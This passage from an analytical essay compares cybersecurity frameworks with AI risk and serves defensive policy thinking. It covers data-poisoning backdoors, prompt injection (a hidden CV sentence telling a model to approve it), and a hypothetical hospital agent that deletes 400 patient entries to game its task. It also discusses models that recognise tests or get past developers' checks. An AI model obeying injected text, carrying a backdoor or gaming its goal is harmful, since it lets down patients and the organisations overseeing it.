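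The study has important limits. Today's leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for them. The main experiments also ended before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and that training might weaken a backdoor. The figure of 250 counts only documents that actually reach the training data. If a developer's filters removed nine in ten, an attacker would have to plant 2,500. That is still a small number of documents to put on the web, so the finding remains troubling even if the exact figure does not hold.

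Data poisoning compromises the integrity of the training data and then of the model trained on it. It can also reduce availability, because a model is useless while a trigger in its input makes it answer with gibberish.

The nearest equivalent in cybersecurity is an attack on the software supply chain, such as the one on the tax program M.E.Doc that led to NotPetya. In both cases, an organisation takes in material from an outsider and its own systems act on it. *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (Dempsey, 2021) argued that the safeguards for software supply chains should also cover AI. One of these is the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that lets a customer quickly check whether the program contains one found to be dangerous.

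Companies made similar proposals for data when NIST asked about AI agents in 2026. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Nielsen suggested "Data Nutrition Labels", which would record where data came from, and that Cloudflare wanted cryptographic proof of the data's origin. Such records would let a developer exclude untrustworthy sources, notice if someone altered the data after collection, and identify which models to withdraw if a source turned out to be corrupt.

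Provenance shows where data came from, not whether they are good. A digital signature on M.E.Doc's poisoned update could have confirmed that it came from M.E.Doc. Provenance is also far more informative for some AI systems than others. A hospital that adapts a model using 5,000 scans from its own archive knows who took them and who could have changed them. If the training data include 260 million web pages by unknown people, knowing each page's address reveals little about who wrote it. Reviewers also could not realistically find the poison by reading the pages. If 250 of the 260 million were bad, a reviewer who read 1,000 random pages a day would take almost three years, on average, to find the first.

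Testing the finished model is not much easier, because a backdoor does nothing until someone uses the trigger. If the trigger were three words in a row from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be a trillion possibilities, and a tester trying 1,000 a second would need more than 30 years to try them all. Trying similar phrases does not help much either. When Souly and colleagues did this, the models mostly behaved normally.

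Developers also can't be sure of repairing a poisoned model. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had introduced it. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether the backdoor is gone. Training a new model on cleaner data would be more reliable, but it could cost tens of millions of dollars, and the developer would need to know which data to leave out. Malicious code in ordinary software can be just as hard to spot, as Merck's experience with M.E.Doc shows, but once engineers find it, they can remove it and check that it is gone, or reinstall an earlier version in an afternoon.

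### Why a database has a fix and a model does not

Many security specialists first understood prompt injection by comparing it with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. If a hospital web page lets patients find an appointment by typing their surname, a badly written program will paste whatever they type into a command. If someone types a piece of SQL instead of a surname, the database may carry it out and reveal or change other patients' records.

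The fix is a "parameterised query", in which the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the surname separately to fill the gap. The command is already set, so the database treats anything in the gap as a surname. If an attacker types SQL, the database only searches for a patient with that text as a surname. The fix works against every such attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet, because it does not depend on recognising them.

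In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that language models do not firmly separate commands from other text. A model receives its instructions and the material it has to work on as a single series of tokens, and predicts what comes next. His example is a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. If an applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, the model may do so.

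Developers can make such attacks harder by labeling outside material as data, training the model to give priority to its real instructions, or scanning the material for suspicious text. David C considers some of these worth doing but warns customers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Filters that look for known phrases are especially weak, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

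A filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Someone who makes 200 independent attempts has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one through, and a skilled attacker will do better by learning from each failure. In their responses to NIST, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited adaptive attacks of this kind that had got past defences more than 90 per cent of the time, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam.

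The harm from a successful attack depends on what the system can do. If a hospital's agent can read patients' records and send email, the confidentiality of those records is at risk. If it can edit the records, their integrity is at risk, and if it can cancel appointments, so is the clinic's availability. David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker directly controls every tool the model can use.

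David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with special permissions that an outsider tricks it into using for them, as a visitor might persuade a hospital porter to unlock the pharmacy. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C argues that they cannot reliably fix it in a language model and should therefore limit the model's permissions.

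Respondents to NIST reached much the same answer. They regarded prompt injection through outside material as the leading threat to agents, and several, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. An ordinary program enforces these rules by checking each action before it happens. It can stop the hospital's agent from sending records to outside addresses even if a malicious letter has completely misled the model.

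In one simple version, which David C takes from an online discussion between two software developers, a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. While reading a patient's email, the agent could request an appointment for that patient, because the patient could too, but it could not open anyone else's file. This is the old security principle of least privilege, except that the agent's permissions change depending on what it is reading.

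Rules outside the model cannot prevent misuse of the actions they allow, so an agent permitted to book appointments can still be tricked into booking the wrong ones. They also cannot prevent harm from the model's answer itself. The recruiter's model can recommend a dishonest applicant without using any tools, and a model that summarises referral letters could leave out an important symptom because of a hidden sentence. The only protection against such answers is a person who reads the original, and the evidence from phishing and over-reliance suggests that people often will not. David C says that if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good one for a language model. Dempsey likewise wrote in 2021 that very risky settings might require a decision not to use AI.

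### Whether the lack of a patch is new

A comparison with older software considerably weakens an argument that critics could make here, that AI is unlike anything security teams have dealt with because they are used to fixing flaws and these flaws have no fix.

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares prompt injection with memory-safety errors. Programs in older languages such as C and C++ can accidentally write data outside the space set aside for it, and an attacker may be able to use this to overwrite other data or take control of the program. Both problems arise from a poor boundary between data and commands. Memory-safety errors account for about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities reported each year, and decades of research on protecting these older languages have had little success.

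The two lasting remedies are to rewrite the program in a safer language, such as Rust or Go, or to prove mathematically that the code is correct. Both are expensive. Williams-King and colleagues say that professional software typically has 15 to 50 errors in every 1,000 lines, so a program of 400,000 lines would have between 6,000 and 20,000. NASA reduced the errors in a program of that size to about four, or 0.01 per 1,000 lines, but spent about $30 million a year on it. Few organisations can afford $75 a year for each line of code, so most use imperfect programs and fix flaws as they turn up.

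Organisations do not always fix software flaws even when patches are available, as Verizon's figures on slow patching show. When a hospital keeps an old scanner that no longer gets updates, its security team can isolate the machine and watch for odd behaviour, which is close to what David C recommends for language models. SQL injection is also a warning, because it was at its worst around 2010, more than a decade after it was first described, and became rare only after years of breaches had led to better habits and safer default settings.

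So security teams have long lived with flaws that they could not, or did not, patch. But prompt injection differs from memory errors in two ways. An engineer who corrects a memory error can check that it has gone, whereas training a model to resist a known attack only makes that attack less likely to work, and slightly different wording may succeed. According to Williams-King and colleagues, one short sentence could override the developer's instructions in OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, and attackers continued to exploit the same weakness after OpenAI introduced a defence. Programmers can also choose a safer language to avoid memory errors altogether, but nobody has yet built a language model that cannot confuse data with instructions.

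The other difference is that isolation makes an agent less useful. An old scanner works well on a separate network because it only has to take pictures. An agent is useful largely because it reads letters from outsiders and acts on them, so each restriction that makes it safer also limits what it can do. The risk from inherited scanners falls as hospitals replace them, while the risk from prompt injection will grow as hospitals install more agents, though they can still choose how much to let the agents do.

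Megas and colleagues' draft profile organises AI security under the CSF's six functions, and all three threats fit within them. The difficulties are mostly in the later functions. A security programme can do a lot to prevent model theft but very little to recover from it, and it can respond to data poisoning only if somebody has noticed it.

| CSF function | Model theft and imitation | Data poisoning | Prompt injection |
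|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Decide who may copy the weights and whether to publish them. | Set standards for data sources and for suppliers of models. | Decide which tasks are too sensitive for a model that reads outsiders' text. |
| Identify | List every copy of the weights and everyone who can reach it. | Record where the data and any pre-trained models came from. | List what each system reads and what its tools can do. |
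| Protect | Restrict access and limit outgoing data. Against imitation, verify customers' identities. | Filter the data and guard them against later changes. | Enforce permissions outside the model, and require human approval for serious actions. |
| Detect | Watch for large transfers. Against imitation, look for patterns across accounts. | Test the model, although tests may miss a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. | Log what the model reads and does, and investigate failed attempts to use tools. |
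| Respond | Shut out the intruder, or ban all the accounts behind a campaign. | Withdraw the model and trace the corrupt source. | Cut off the agent's permissions. |
| Recover | Close the route. Nobody can retrieve the copied weights or answers. | Retrain on cleaner data, or return to a version from before the poisoning. | Reverse the agent's actions where possible. The weakness itself remains. |

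## Harm without an attacker

Model theft, data poisoning and prompt injection all start with an attacker. The strongest difference critics claim between cybersecurity and AI risk is that security teams look for an adversary and a breach, whereas an AI system can hurt people when there is neither. Khlaaf therefore distinguishes protecting a system from protecting people against it.

Defenders reply that security has always covered accidents too. A hospital that cannot open its records has lost their availability, whether a criminal encrypted the files or a builder cut through a cable, and it can use the same backups in either case. The defenders' best recent example is a fault at a cybersecurity company.

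### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the core of Windows and loads early as the computer starts, so a fault there can stop the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a configuration file to help Falcon recognise a new attack technique, and computers that received it began to crash. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) reports that the company corrected the file 78 minutes later and that the problem was unrelated to a cyberattack.

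CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch in a new feature, which engineers had defined with 21 inputs although the code that ran it supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, partly because the tests and the first files released to customers had a "wildcard" in the 21st place, which matches any value, so Falcon didn't try to read that input. The file released on 19 July required a specific value there. When Falcon tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, it went past the end of the list into other memory and crashed Windows. An automatic checker had passed the file because it too was written for 21 inputs.

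Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the outage grounded flights, forced broadcasters off air and cut customers off from healthcare and banking. Correcting the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of Falcon installations on Windows to come back online.

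The CSF's functions fit this accident well. A hospital following the framework would have asked how CrowdStrike tested its updates (Govern) and would have listed the computers running Falcon and the services that depended on them (Identify). Protect covers testing a change before everyone receives it, and Detect covers noticing that the first machines have failed. Under Respond, the hospital would sort its X-ray queue by hand while CrowdStrike withdrew the file. Under Recover, its staff would repair the computers in order of importance.

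CrowdStrike concluded afterwards that it should release such files in stages. If it had sent this one to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed, and its engineers would have had time to stop the file from reaching the rest. CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when they receive the files, although a hospital that delays a file goes without the newest protection until it arrives.

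Critics can point out that CrowdStrike said the outage was "not a security incident", as the Associated Press reported in *Cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike said an issue that has caused major disruptions* (2024). CrowdStrike told investors about the outage under the heading "Other Events", according to Board Cybersecurity's *2024-07-22 CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. Cybersecurity Incident* (2024), although US companies have a separate heading for cybersecurity incidents.

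This is weak evidence about what security covers, because a security company has a strong reason to assure customers that nobody has broken in. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these disclosures, also defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" that endangers the reporting company's own systems or information, according to JD Supra. Most of the trouble was on customers' computers, so an airline whose computers crashed would have had a better case for calling the outage a cybersecurity incident. The SEC generally regards an accident as unauthorised, so an accident can qualify even without malicious activity, according to a passage quoted in Casey's *SEC Disclosure Rule Covers Accidental Data Loss*.

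So the defenders are right that security covers accidents, at least those that stop a system from working. But an AI developer is usually in the position of CrowdStrike, whose product did the harm, rather than that of the airlines, whose systems were harmed. CrowdStrike's remedies were more tests and a slower release, which are ordinary quality control and would make just as much sense without hackers. The crashes were also obvious to everyone, whereas a diagnostic model that misses collapsed lungs keeps running with no visible sign of failure.

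### People with valid access

Security teams also deal with insider risk, the risk that people with legitimate access will cause harm. A payroll clerk who steals and a nurse who reads a celebrity's medical file both use their own passwords. An employer cannot know what each employee intends, so it relies on controls that work whatever the motive. It gives people only the access their jobs require, asks for a second signature on large payments, and investigates unusual activity, such as a clerk opening 500 files in one night.

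An AI agent with its own account resembles such an employee. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Ericsson, in its comments to NIST, called agents "new insiders" and wanted to manage them under "zero trust", the principle that a system should check every request, even one from inside the network. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) had already counted an uncompromised model as a security risk if its own behaviour threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, even with no adversary involved. One of its examples was specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of a goal but defeats its purpose.

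The comparison has limits, because some of what restrains employees does not work on software. The prospect of dismissal or prison deters many clerks, and most know unwritten rules that nobody has thought to give the agent. Agents also work faster. In the 15 minutes it might take a colleague to notice a problem, a clerk who deletes 10 records a minute would delete 150, while an agent that deletes 10,000 a minute would delete 150,000.

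A second signature is useful because two employees seldom have the same motive or make the same mistake at the same time. Two copies of one agent may well make the same mistake, so having one approve the other's work could add little protection. A hospital would need the second approval to come from a person, a different model or a fixed rule.

### The legal meaning of an incident

Whether an organisation calls an event a security incident can determine who investigates it, what evidence they keep and whom they have to tell. Under the U.S. Code (2014), an incident is an occurrence that endangers, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. An occurrence also counts if it violates, or threatens to violate, the law or an organisation's security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. NIST's incident response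 guide, SP 800-61, has the same definition.

In March 2026 Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that neither the federal law nor the guide fits an authorised agent that causes harm. The difficulty comes largely from the phrase "without lawful authority". It distinguishes a burglar from an employee well enough, because an employee's authority comes with a job that employer and employee both broadly understand. An agent, however, may receive its authority as a list of permissions, which sets out what it can do but not what the permissions are for.

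Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to clear the list of patients who are overdue for a follow-up scan. The managers expect it to book the scans. The agent has permission to book appointments and also to delete entries, because staff sometimes enter a patient twice. Deleting entries is quicker than finding appointments, so the agent deletes all 400. The patients still need scans, but they are no longer on the list.

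| Part of the definition | The agent's deletions |
|---|---|
| An occurrence that actually or imminently endangers something | Yes. The entries have gone. |
| The integrity, confidentiality or availability of information | Integrity and availability, yes. The law's meaning of integrity includes guarding against improper destruction. Confidentiality is intact, since nobody has seen anything new. |
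| Without lawful authority | Doubtful. The hospital owns the list and gave the agent permission to delete entries. Managers could say that they meant only duplicates, but the permission did not include that limit. |
| Or a violation of law | Possibly, if a law requires the hospital to keep such entries. |
| Or of security policies or procedures | Probably not. The agent used its own account and stayed within its permissions. |
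| Or of acceptable use policies | Only if the hospital has a relevant rule, such as one against removing overdue patients without a doctor's approval, and the rule applies to agents. |

The hospital's deleted entries may therefore count as an incident only if somebody foresaw the behaviour and wrote a rule against it. If an intruder with a stolen password had deleted the same 400 entries, the deletion would certainly count, although the patients would be no worse off.

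This defect looks repairable. The hospital could let the agent delete an entry only when another entry for the same patient remains. Any other deletion would then break a rule, and the software could block it. That rule would cover only one foreseen mistake. A broader rule, that an agent has authority only for actions that serve the purpose of its task, would cover unforeseen ones, but somebody would have to judge afterwards whether an action served that purpose. Courts and employers often make that kind of judgement about people. The SEC has also shown that a regulator can stretch the word "unauthorized" to cover accidents, but in its example, a company exposes customer data by mistake and an outsider still gets access that nobody granted.

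NIST has begun to separate attacks on AI from harm that AI causes without an attack. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, proposed a category for each. Its working definition of an attack still includes the condition "without lawful authority". The second category drops that condition and covers harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system whose security nobody has compromised. The hospital's deleted list would fit there.

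But the boundary is not settled. Raunak and Cihon list specification gaming in the second category, outside cybersecurity, although NIST had described it four months earlier as a possible security risk. The agent's deletions belong in both categories, since they damaged the hospital's data and harmed its patients. If two NIST teams write separate guidance, the hospital will need to know which to follow, or at least that the two agree. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA used the CSF as the basis for their guidance on uninstructed agent behaviour in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, but said that such behaviour raised novel considerations.

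### Whether training is an adversary

An agent that empties a list of patients instead of helping them is a small example of the problem alignment researchers study: how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some of these researchers recommend a "security mindset", which means assuming that any plan for making a system safe will fail, and looking for how it will fail before relying on it.

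Quintin Pope disagrees. Security specialists learned to think this way because they face opponents who study a defence and look for a way round it. Pope argues that the mathematical laws governing training are not opponents of this kind. Training adjusts a model's numbers to improve a score, and it does not invent countermeasures to a researcher's precautions. If a model learns a shortcut instead of the intended rule, researchers can change the data or the scoring and try again. Pope thinks they have made enormous progress on this, and cites a language model that relied on superficial patterns early in its training but tended to use real rules of grammar after more training.

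Pope's critics reply that a misaligned system would be an adversary even if the training that produced it was not. It might anticipate its developers' checks and act to get past them. Pope accepts this and agrees that security thinking would be appropriate once such a system existed, so the two sides disagree mainly about how easily training produces one. The critics think that most combinations of data and scoring would give a capable system the wrong goals. If they are right, a researcher has to think like a defender while choosing the data, because the adversary may exist by the time training ends.

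Pope said that a security mindset would be a terrible approach to raising a child with good values. A critic answered that parents childproof their homes, but conceded that childproofing is not really about values. A cupboard lock keeps a toddler away from the bleach but does not teach kindness, so parents have to teach that separately. Permissions for an AI agent are like the lock, and they can work whether or not Pope is right about training.

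Some security habits are useful even without an attacker. *Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who had worked in computer security since 2000, recommends "abuser stories", which required developers to imagine at least three ways somebody could misuse each new feature. If the hospital's managers had tried to imagine three ways to clear the overdue list without helping any patients, they would probably have thought of deleting entries.

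The essay also describes a client whose website had the same problem every year. Whenever a test attack got in, the client's programmers blocked that particular attack but left the underlying flaw, so the next year's test succeeded with slightly different text. An AI developer who trains away each bad behaviour as it appears could make the same mistake. But this experience shows more about how defences fail than about how to make AI safe. The essay reports lasting solutions for only about 80 per cent of the flaws in web applications, and predicts that alignment will be far harder.

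The dispute is about research method, so it bears only indirectly on the design of frameworks. Most organisations that follow the CSF or the AI RMF will never train a large model, and neither framework depends on a theory of how goals form during training. The dispute matters more when an organisation interprets test results. A good score is reasonable evidence that a model will behave well in similar conditions if the model has no tendency to deceive its testers. The score is much weaker evidence if the model might behave well only because it recognises the test, and the testers then need to look for deception as a fraud investigator would. The AI RMF's Measure function allows both kinds of test, but someone has to decide which kind the model requires.

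### When every permission is respected

Better definitions and narrower permissions would help with the hospital's deleted list, because the managers could have forbidden what the agent did. In other cases there is no specific action to forbid in advance, or there is one that the organisation does not want to forbid.

The biased lending model is one example. Suppose it approves 60 of every 100 applicants from one district but only 45 of every 100 equally reliable applicants from another. About 15 of every 100 applicants in the second district miss a loan they would have had in the first, and none of them can tell that this is why. The lender's security logs record thousands of normal decisions by an authorised system.

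The risk management process still applies here. The lender can list who might be harmed, compare approval rates by district, decide how large a gap is tolerable, change the model and compare again. With 1,000 applicants from each district, it would see about 600 approvals in one and 450 in the other, a difference far too large to be chance. But the lender has to decide to make this comparison, and NIST's new work may not prompt it to, because Raunak and Cihon plan to concentrate on harm to national security and public safety. The keynote speaker at the same workshop listed discrimination among the familiar risks that AI is changing, according to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026).

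A model that can explain how to make a virus more infectious is dangerous before anyone asks it to, so defining an incident as an "occurrence" leaves this risk out. A developer can reduce part of the risk with security controls, such as guarding the weights, checking who its customers are and having the model refuse certain requests. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, suggests that refusal rules turn some misuse into a security matter, because a hosted model that answers a request it should have refused has suffered a security incident. By that reasoning, if the developer had set no such rule, the same answer would not be a security incident, though it would be just as dangerous.

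None of these controls removes the ability itself, and they do little if the model uses it on its own initiative through tools its developer gave it. Under the process, the developer still has to test for the ability before release and decide whether to go ahead. The process is less useful for the next step, deciding how much risk to accept, if the harm could be irreversible.

The process fails most clearly when the harm comes from a use that the organisation wants. A landlord might use a model to find the tenants who can least afford to move and raise their rents the most. The data are secure, the predictions are accurate and the model does what the landlord intends. If the landlord follows the AI RMF conscientiously, the harm to tenants will appear on the list of risks. But the landlord also decides which risks are tolerable, and may well accept this one. The tenants need legal protection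 or a landlord with different aims, because neither cybersecurity safeguards nor going through the cycle more carefully would help them.

Most professional incident responders think their process can cope with AI, though they disagree about how much it has to change. Robert Saul, who runs a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, told the May workshop that AI incidents call for the same planning cycle with new assets and new kinds of failure. The failures he lists include slow changes in a model's behaviour that may not set off any ordinary alert. The Japan AI Safety Institute has likewise extended existing incident response frameworks instead of replacing them. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who answered NIST's questions about agents widely agreed with this approach.

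Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity told the workshop that AI needs neither an entirely new model nor just the existing plans. The old cycle still applies, he said, but agents worsen a weakness in each phase until current plans stop working. For example, a hospital can usually contain an intruder by cutting off part of the network, but the agent that deleted the overdue list was using permissions it was supposed to have, so the staff would have to revoke them. Agents are also harder to investigate. An agent may act differently if the staff run it again, so they can reconstruct what it did only if they recorded enough beforehand.

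These speakers were mostly thinking about attacks and agents, where someone will eventually notice that data have changed or gone missing. The biased lender may do harm without anyone noticing, so an organisation has to count harms regularly rather than wait for someone to report them. McGregor, who runs a public database of AI incidents, notes that these counts also need a measure of use. Self-driving cars are becoming more common and safer per mile. If they drove twice as many miles with 30 per cent fewer accidents per mile, accidents would still rise by 40 per cent, and anyone who counted only accidents would think the cars were becoming less safe.

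Organisations also learn from each other's incidents, and the absence of an attacker makes this harder. McGregor observes that companies work together on security because it makes all their products more secure. Records of a product's accidents are as useful for preventing the next one, but they could also help an injured customer sue the company. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University told the workshop that reports of AI incidents often rely on second-hand accounts and lack information about the systems involved. Her recommendations included a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a way to submit reports confidentially. A voluntary framework like the CSF can advise companies to learn from accidents, but it can't require them to share the details with each other.
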